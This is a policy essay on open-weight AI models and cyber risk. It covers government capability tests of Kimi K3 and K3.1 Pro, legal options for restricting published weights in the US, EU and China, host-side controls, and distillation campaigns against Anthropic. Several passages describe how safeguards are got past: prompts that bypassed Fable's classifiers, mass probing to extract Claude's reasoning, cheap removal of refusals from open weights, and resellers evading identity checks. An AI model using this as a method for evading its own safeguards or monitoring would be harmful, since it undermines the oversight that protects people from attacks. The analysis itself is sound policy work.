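*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on two tests. In Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a model receives one of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to turn it into a working attack. All 41 were found after 2023. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to reading and changing its memory and finally running any code on the target. The second test was The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per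 run.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Attacks that reached the final stage | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the US models' average score on ExploitBench. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

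The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, but customers get them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network. The results therefore show a large gap in ability but probably overstate the gap in what an attacker could use.

Two tests are also a weak basis for ranking models. The institutes' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders or security software and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. K3's one complete run shows that it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network once it has initial access.

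By December an open model had done much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, and that neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 came out in June, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about five months later. AISI concludes that the delay has "broadly held" while open models have become better at hacking.

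This result is discouraging for Moonshot's attempt to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from its training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more post-training, so the removal couldn't have erased what K3 had already learned. K3.1 Pro still matched the best closed models of June without the data, though it might have been better at hacking with it.

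### What an attack run costs

AISI's July tests also compared prices. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Differences were similar on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

- Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2.
- Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, against $0.28 for V4-Pro.

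These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the actual costs may differ. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network, and repeating an attack achieves little if the model always fails at the same step.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run in AISI's later tests. The earlier $85 figure isn't directly comparable because it is AISI's cost per run, whether or not the attack succeeded. If half of those runs succeeded, each success would cost $170.

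Low prices can make an open model attractive to attackers before it matches the best closed ones. The time open models take to catch up gives little protection against attacks like those CrowdStrike studied, which mostly used older models.

### How much do the extra months help?

Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have looked like existing trends speeding up. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

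Lambert became less confident after "Black October", when researchers disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly defends his argument, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

Lambert is right that some of the predictions in April were too dramatic. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, and that head start may partly explain the relative calm that followed. The calm is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened without the head start.

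In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed with them that governments can no longer keep such capabilities away from attackers. That is probably true in the long run, but a few months' delay still matters if defenders use the time to make repairs that would otherwise come too late.

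After a vulnerability is found, someone has to write a fix and get it onto people's machines, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the weakness. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack the Firefox browser. They gave the model security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. The model built a working attack on each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer.

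After more than $100,000 of preparation and testing, each attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, but these failed. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them quickly.

A few months of early access therefore help most with software whose makers can issue fixes quickly and whose users install them. They help much less with old hospital equipment that nobody updates, or with a biological threat for which a vaccine could take years.

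### Could a rule keep open models behind?

Deliberately delaying the release of weights could give defenders more time. For example, governments could forbid developers from publishing weights until six months after a closed model first reached the same level of ability.

The length of the wait under such a rule would depend heavily on the test. K3.1 Pro's weights would have stayed private until about the beginning of March 2027 by Raschka's measure of general ability, but only until December 2026 by AISI's comparison with Mythos 5. A rule based on specific dangerous capabilities makes more sense, because a model that is only better at translation or accounting gives defenders nothing to prepare for. Developers would still dispute the choice of tests. Closed developers would also decide when each waiting period began, and they would have a commercial reason to want it long.

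Enforcement is even harder. The US government could impose a six-month rule on American companies, but the leading open models are Chinese. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was already 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December, so the rule would have delayed it by only about a week. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it, and a ban wouldn't stop an attacker who already had the weights.

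China's government could impose a waiting period on its own developers, but they would lose users to any foreign competitor that published sooner. For the rule to work, both governments would have to adopt it, along with any other country where a company could build and publish a comparable model. If one capable developer waited four months while all the others waited six, attackers would have to wait only four. The participating countries would also have to prevent theft of the closed weights.

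Developers already delay the release of weights for short periods. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own services before publishing the weights. For K3, the delay was eleven days, which gave AISI and CAISI time to test the model and warn people about it. Eleven days is far too short for most of the repairs a new hacking capability might require. Moonshot's limit on cyber capability wouldn't guarantee a longer delay either, because the limit rises as soon as a stronger closed model comes out.

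## What can the law do about published weights?

A government that wants a longer delay, or no release at all, has to decide whom its law should bind. News reports use "ban" for several different legal acts, each of which applies to different people.

| Legal act | Whom it binds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding developers to publish | Developers under that government's authority | Developers elsewhere, and everyone who already has a copy |
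| Forbidding residents to download or use a model | Residents, and companies that host or distribute the model in the country | Users abroad, and residents who break the law in private |
| Penalising a foreign developer | Its suppliers, customers and investors, and through them the developer | Anyone who only downloads the free file |
| Requiring tests before release | Developers that want to sell or publish in that market | Developers that can do without the market, and people who alter the model later |

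When a law takes effect matters as much as what it targets. A testing requirement or a ban on publishing can take effect before any copies of the weights exist. Bans on use and penalties for foreign developers usually come later, when the weights are already on machines in many countries.

### Why American export rules skip published weights

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. Cremean (2026) places the Export Control Reform Act at the centre of American policy on AI exports. In 2024 members of Congress proposed the ENFORCE Act, an export-control bill that, according to Just Security, could effectively have prohibited American developers from releasing open-weight models. Congress didn't pass the bill, though Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it necessary after Reuters reported that researchers linked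 to China's military had used one of Meta's Llama models.

The Biden administration chose a narrower rule in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as the 2023 reporting order. The rule exempted every "published" model, a provision quoted in *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Commerce Department explained that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now.

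The framework also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. This wrote a version of marginal risk into law, including its rising baseline, because each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

Exempting published weights also gave developers a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule covered models trained abroad on American-controlled hardware, unless their developers published the weights. A foreign company could therefore avoid American licensing by making its model available to everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

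The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that Washington now has no legal tool for controlling weights. That is roughly right for published weights but too broad for closed ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by letter on two of Anthropic's hosted models, then later lifted it.

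The exemption for published material was in force before the framework and remained in force after it. The export regulations generally treat technology and software as "published" once anyone can get them and is free to pass them on, and they don't cover most published material. An open download on Hugging Face meets this definition, but one that requires the developer's approval probably doesn't. A developer that vets recipients can therefore face more export duties than one that doesn't.

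The Commerce Department wrote this exemption and has narrowed it before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the rules, and so are certain files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. The department could try to add the weights of dangerous models to these exceptions. That would bind American developers such as Amazon and Meta, but would do little about a company in China that uploads its own model.

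### Sanctions law and information

A president who wanted to act against a foreign developer would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president block transactions with foreign companies during a declared emergency. But Congress exempted "information or informational materials" in any format, so that sanctions wouldn't stop Americans from exchanging books, films and news with people in hostile countries.

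In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because this exemption covers the informational materials the app carries. A developer of open weights could argue that a freely available file of numbers is informational material too. The government could answer that weights are more like a machine than a book, since people download them to do work and can't read them. The statute's examples include compact disks and artworks but not software, so either side could win.

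Even if the exemption covers the file, it might not cover paying Moonshot for API access or signing a commercial licence for K3. Those are transactions in services or rights, which the government would have a stronger case for blocking. Sanctions might therefore cut off Moonshot's American income but leave the free download lawful.

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. Commerce has separate powers over foreign technology, which it used that year against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It barred Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States but didn't penalise people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates, but a downloaded model works as well as before.

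### Are weights protected speech?

Any American law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

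Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. No person writes them, and almost nobody can learn an idea by reading them. But researchers do communicate findings by publishing models, and a model produces text that people read. Courts would probably treat weights as partly expressive and apply the middle level of review that the *Corley* court used. Under that test, a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and can't restrict much more speech than it needs to.

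A law limited to models that have been shown to help build biological weapons could well survive a constitutional challenge. A ban on all Chinese open models would be harder to defend, because it would cover translation models as well as dangerous ones. Moonshot has little claim to constitutional protection while it operates abroad, but the Supreme Court has recognised Americans' right to receive foreign publications. Requiring permission before publication would add another problem, because courts are especially suspicious of licensing speech in advance.

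The government would probably cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the TikTok law. That decision relied heavily on the danger that China's government could obtain data about Americans through the app. A hosted Chinese chatbot raises a similar worry, but a model running offline on an American company's own computers sends nothing to China.

### The sanctions threatened against Moonshot

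The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how these legal acts get mixed up. Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (20 July 2026) reported that officials were again considering a ban, which would be nearly impossible to enforce against downloadable weights. Two days later the dispute shifted from Americans' use of the model to Moonshot's conduct, when the White House accused the company of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

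Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, such as chips and software, and its terms don't forbid Americans from downloading what the company publishes. Many American businesses would probably stop using a listed company's models out of caution, but an attacker would have no reason to.

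China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Moonshot published K3's weights despite the threat, on 27 July, five days after the White House's accusation and a day ahead of its own schedule.

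*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes narrower measures instead, including limits on government purchases, technical defences at American laboratories and support for American open models. Diplomacy may partly explain the lack of listings. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

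Moonshot did eventually face some pressure, through its access to hardware. In November it dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the US government announced a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Such a penalty can make the next model harder to build, but it does not affect existing ones.

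### The federal review and its missing models

The administration has also set up a safety review for advanced models but has published little about it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The review is formally voluntary, but he doubts that it is voluntary in practice, because companies that refuse to take part risk export controls or some other intervention.

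One argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. Another concerns competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open ones. A review also takes time and staff, which a company like Meta can spare more easily than a start-up.

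MacCarthy replies that the reasons for reviewing a model don't depend on how its developer distributes it. His best example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, publishing the weights would exempt the new version from review, even though Meta couldn't withdraw the weights if something went wrong.

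His answer to the point about removable safeguards is less convincing. He says people can also strip protections from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. But a closed developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the account, and distillation produces a different and usually weaker model. It would be better to concede that safeguards can be removed and to test the model without them. Such a review would be more useful for open weights than for closed ones, since it is the last chance to change the decision to release them.

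The competition argument is stronger, but it depends on how burdensome the review is. A two-week review of only the most capable models would hardly drive developers away. A slow one with unclear standards might, and companies have little way of knowing which they would get from a secretive programme. Open models can also still be examined despite the exclusion. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, assessed K3 before Moonshot released the weights, although Moonshot didn't have to act on the findings.

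Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. These requirements would bind only the laboratories that accept the offer.

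### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act requires testing of the most capable models but doesn't ban open weights. It applies to whoever places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market, so a Beijing developer that publishes on Hugging Face can come under the Act.

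All such developers have duties on documentation and copyright. For open models, the Act lifts three of them:

- keeping technical documentation for regulators;
- preparing information for companies that build on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

Open developers still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of their training data. This division makes sense because outsiders can learn much of what the documentation would cover from the published model, but they can't tell from the weights whose work the developer trained on.

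The exemption requires a free licence as well as public weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if, for example, it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial terms for particular uses. K3's licence probably fails because it requires large companies that sell model access to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties also apply to open models, because publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect but doesn't make it less dangerous.

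A standard approximation shows where K3 might fall. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and K3 has about 104 billion active parameters. It would therefore reach the threshold after

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Several recent large models were trained on more than that, so K3 is probably above the threshold. Its developer could still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

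These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A developer could obey by deleting the download page, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

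The enforcement powers are only four months old, and their effect on a company with few European assets is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues think open weights stretch existing governance frameworks. For example, under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that, so whoever uploads the modified version would normally have none of these duties.

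### China's support for open release

China's government has the most direct power over the leading open models, because it can order their developers not to publish. So far it has mostly encouraged them to publish. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, then for stronger awareness of risk and AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as leaving the tension between these goals unresolved, not as a promise to keep models open whatever the risk. China's main regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis.

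Beijing has practical reasons to favour open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States, according to Cheung and Wang. When models are published, foreign companies can host them and foreign programmers can improve them. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the models, and government or military users can run them offline on secret data. Publication also wins trust abroad. A director at Z.AI said that American customers wouldn't accept its API, so the company could enter that market only by being open.

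Chinese security rules are stricter for AI services than for published weights. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China may have to register it and pass a security assessment, and the company must follow political content rules. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because anyone trying to reach many people in China still has to pass identity checks on closely watched platforms. He thinks a cyber disaster or a demonstrated biological threat would be more likely to change their approach to published weights. Officials may also expect American laboratories to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing a few months to react.

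That expectation is risky because K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 at hacking in about five months. If a danger took longer than that to become obvious, the Chinese weights would already be public.

China showed signs of tightening its control of open models in 2026. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that basic open models be registered, that frontier ones face security assessments and export controls, and that technology central to national security have little or no open release. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

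On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

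China's draft export controls cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore keep selling access to such a model abroad, but would need permission to hand over the weights. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain.

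Those concessions don't settle whether a developer needs a licence for the first upload of a new model. The public-domain exemption protects K3, which is already published, but a new model isn't in the public domain until it is published. It also isn't clear when a general-purpose model "contains" a restricted technology. K3.1 Pro can find vulnerabilities because it is good at programming, so a broad reading would cover every leading open model. A narrow reading might cover only specialised hacking tools.

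The CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri saw the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. The evidence for such a shift is mixed. The ministry required exporters to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft, but Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, during the public consultation. The proposal hadn't stopped frontier releases by then, though a final rule could be stricter in practice than the draft.

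### What a national ban would achieve

The effect of a ban depends mostly on whether the developer works in the country that imposes it. Suppose that 100 attackers plan to use a newly published Chinese model against American targets, and 80 of them live outside the United States. An American ban on downloading and hosting the model wouldn't bind those 80. If half of the other 20 gave up because of the ban, the number of attackers would fall by a tenth, while nearly every law-abiding American company and laboratory would lose the model.

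These numbers are invented, and a ban would work better against crimes that local amateurs commit. MacCarthy argues that critics are too quick to call enforcement impossible, because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or use them through a cloud company, and American law can reach both. He compares a ban to laws against child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though people can copy the files. The comparison supports his claim that a ban can push something out of ordinary use, but it is less helpful for a capability that one skilled group could use to do enormous damage.

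A ban would also take tools away from defenders such as Hugging Face, an American company that used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in.

A national ban is better suited to other goals. A government may worry that a foreign model has hidden flaws, or that its own industry is becoming dependent on a rival's products. It can address the first worry in its own offices through purchasing rules, without banning the model for everyone else. A government can also use access to a large market as a bargaining tool. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model, open or closed, into the American market if it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Moonshot might accept tests to keep its paying American customers, but a developer that wanted only influence or prestige could publish its model without taking them.

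A Chinese rule against publishing would have a much larger effect, because it would apply before the first copy left the company. If all Chinese developers had stopped publishing, leaving Amazon's Ergo as the leading open model, the delay before open models caught up might have grown from about two months to nearly six, by Raschka's measure. The longer delay would last only until a developer outside China published a better model.

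## Can control be placed on hosted access and download sites?

A company that runs a model for other people can refuse a request or close an account without waiting for a new law. It can do this with closed models and with open-weight models that people use through its service. The effect depends on how well the company can tell dangerous users from ordinary ones.

### Following a request through a host

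A host can start checking users when they open an account. It sees a payment method and a rough location, and it can ask for proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can demand verification when it sees signs of problems such as resold access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail.

Checking the identity of only suspicious customers is a reasonable response to detectors that make mistakes. Suppose a host has a million accounts, and 5,000 of them belong to people collecting outputs to copy the model. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 4,750 copiers and 9,950 ordinary customers. If the host banned every flagged account, it would lose about two ordinary customers for each copier. An identity check lets most of the ordinary customers continue, though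 it takes some of their time and privacy.

Each request then passes through filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the filters for hacking work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the conversation and stop the model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. When they block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Because classifiers sometimes miss things, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the filter will then usually get only harmless help, and would need a much broader bypass to get help with a serious attack. This safety margin means that programmers also get blocked when their ordinary work looks like hacking, as Hugging Face's security team did when it investigated its own break-in.

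Filters work badly when the harmful and harmless versions of a request look the same. Anthropic found one account whose operator resold access to more than a dozen customers. In about an hour, one customer used Claude to write an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could help someone weaken a virus or strengthen one, and Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the request. They also let through most of the work on two state-supported toxin projects, because Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' intentions. Anthropic did ban the accounts behind those projects, but for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is to vet the users.

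After the model answers, the host can keep the exchange and look for patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this has real drawbacks with customers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is gathering training data. Anthropic then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation and close them together.

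### The argument for relying on hosts

Stout argues that hosts may be the "least-cost avoiders", a term from law and economics for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A host sees new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator could, and it can improve its security faster than a legislature can pass a law. Stout adds that restricting open models while tolerating weak security at closed laboratories would protect those laboratories from the consequences of their failures.

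Stout is right that hosts are well placed to act, but they don't have enough reason to. If a competitor copies a closed model and publishes the result, the original developer loses some sales, while the victims of any later attack bear the rest of the losses. A host that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on detection. Least-cost arguments often support making the cheapest avoider legally liable, which would correct this, but Stout mostly expects security work and competition to be enough.

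Hosts also can't control people who run the weights themselves, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. Host controls are therefore most valuable for capabilities that only closed models have. In hacking, the best open model was recently about five months behind the best closed one.

### Distillation as a test

Hosts find it hard to stop people from copying a model through its own service, because copiers mostly ask for the same things as paying customers, such as good code or careful reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

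Over those 45 days, the Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop much of the campaign would also have restricted ordinary customers.

By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days they cover.

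| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Z.AI, for example, used most of one batch to clean up outputs it had already collected. The counts include only the exchanges Anthropic detected, so nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of the total they represent. Moonshot's total was almost seven times its February figure, which could mean more copying, better detection or both.

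Hosts seem fairly good at recognising a large campaign but much worse at ending it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another group. In a separate case, a laboratory sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests to test whether any would make it reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the few that succeeded were enough for the laboratory to start a larger campaign.

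Uren doubts that identity checks can solve this. A grey market in mainland China sells access to American models at discounts of as much as 70% to 90%, and its sellers have found ways around the checks. Their customers include students, professors and ordinary developers. Some sellers also log these customers' exchanges with the models and sell the logs to model developers. A host could therefore identify a real person with a genuine question and still supply training data to a competitor.

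Hosts can also make outputs less useful for copying. Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, go further and recommend that companies share intelligence with each other and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers would make stolen data less valuable, but they are risky because the evidence of copying is uncertain. A legitimate customer may rely on a subtly worse answer without realising it, whereas a customer blocked by a filter knows that something went wrong and can complain.

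### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (Reuters, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. The security agencies repeated the distillation accusation in a September advisory, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The advisory doesn't give the number of exchanges involved.

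The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Fable was publicly available for about 18 days before the launch. That is enough time to collect examples for the last stages of training, which can need fairly few, but probably too little to influence K3's pre-training. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot also mostly concerns Opus models. The agencies list several older Claude and GPT models that Moonshot copied from, starting in mid-2025, so distillation could have contributed a good deal to K3 even if Fable contributed little.

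China's Commerce Ministry made a similar point about dates in its denial. In CSET's translation, the ministry says that Washington has ignored the "extremely short interval" between the Chinese and American releases, and that the claims lack any actual evidence. The short interval counts against heavy use of Fable but has little bearing on whether there was copying from older models. The American agencies haven't published the evidence that would settle the question.

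The ministry's claim that American companies also distil Chinese models has some support. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But K2.5 is a published model, and Washington's complaint is about covert copying through fraudulent accounts. Axios reports that the administration has tried to distinguish that conduct from open-weight development, which it supports.

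### From a stolen transcript to a published model

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can transfer some of a closed model's abilities to an open one. Once a developer publishes the new model's weights, people can use those abilities without a host monitoring them. The closed model's safeguards don't carry over, because the new model learns from the answers and not from the host's filters. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biology or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If that holds generally, a host can't solve the problem by protecting only its answers on dangerous topics.

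According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to distill Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up when the host's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's best model, which they judged less protected. Fable's safeguards worked, but Z.AI needed only one capable model with weaker safeguards. It published GLM-5.3's weights after a staged release, and the model turned out to be able to build complete exploits. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing its competitors' progress to copying.

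### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government tried a much blunter form of access control in June. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of the researchers' report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States.

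Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

A host can estimate which country a request comes from, but that doesn't establish the user's nationality. A Canadian engineer in Ohio looks like any other customer there, and an American travelling in Japan looks foreign. A business account may have thousands of users whom the host has never met. Checking passports would have taken far longer than the order allowed, and it wouldn't have stopped an American customer from passing answers to someone else.

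Anthropic obeyed but objected that the evidence was too weak to justify recalling the model. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the model back. But if the results are right, the order added very little security, since anyone who lost Fable could do the same work with another model.

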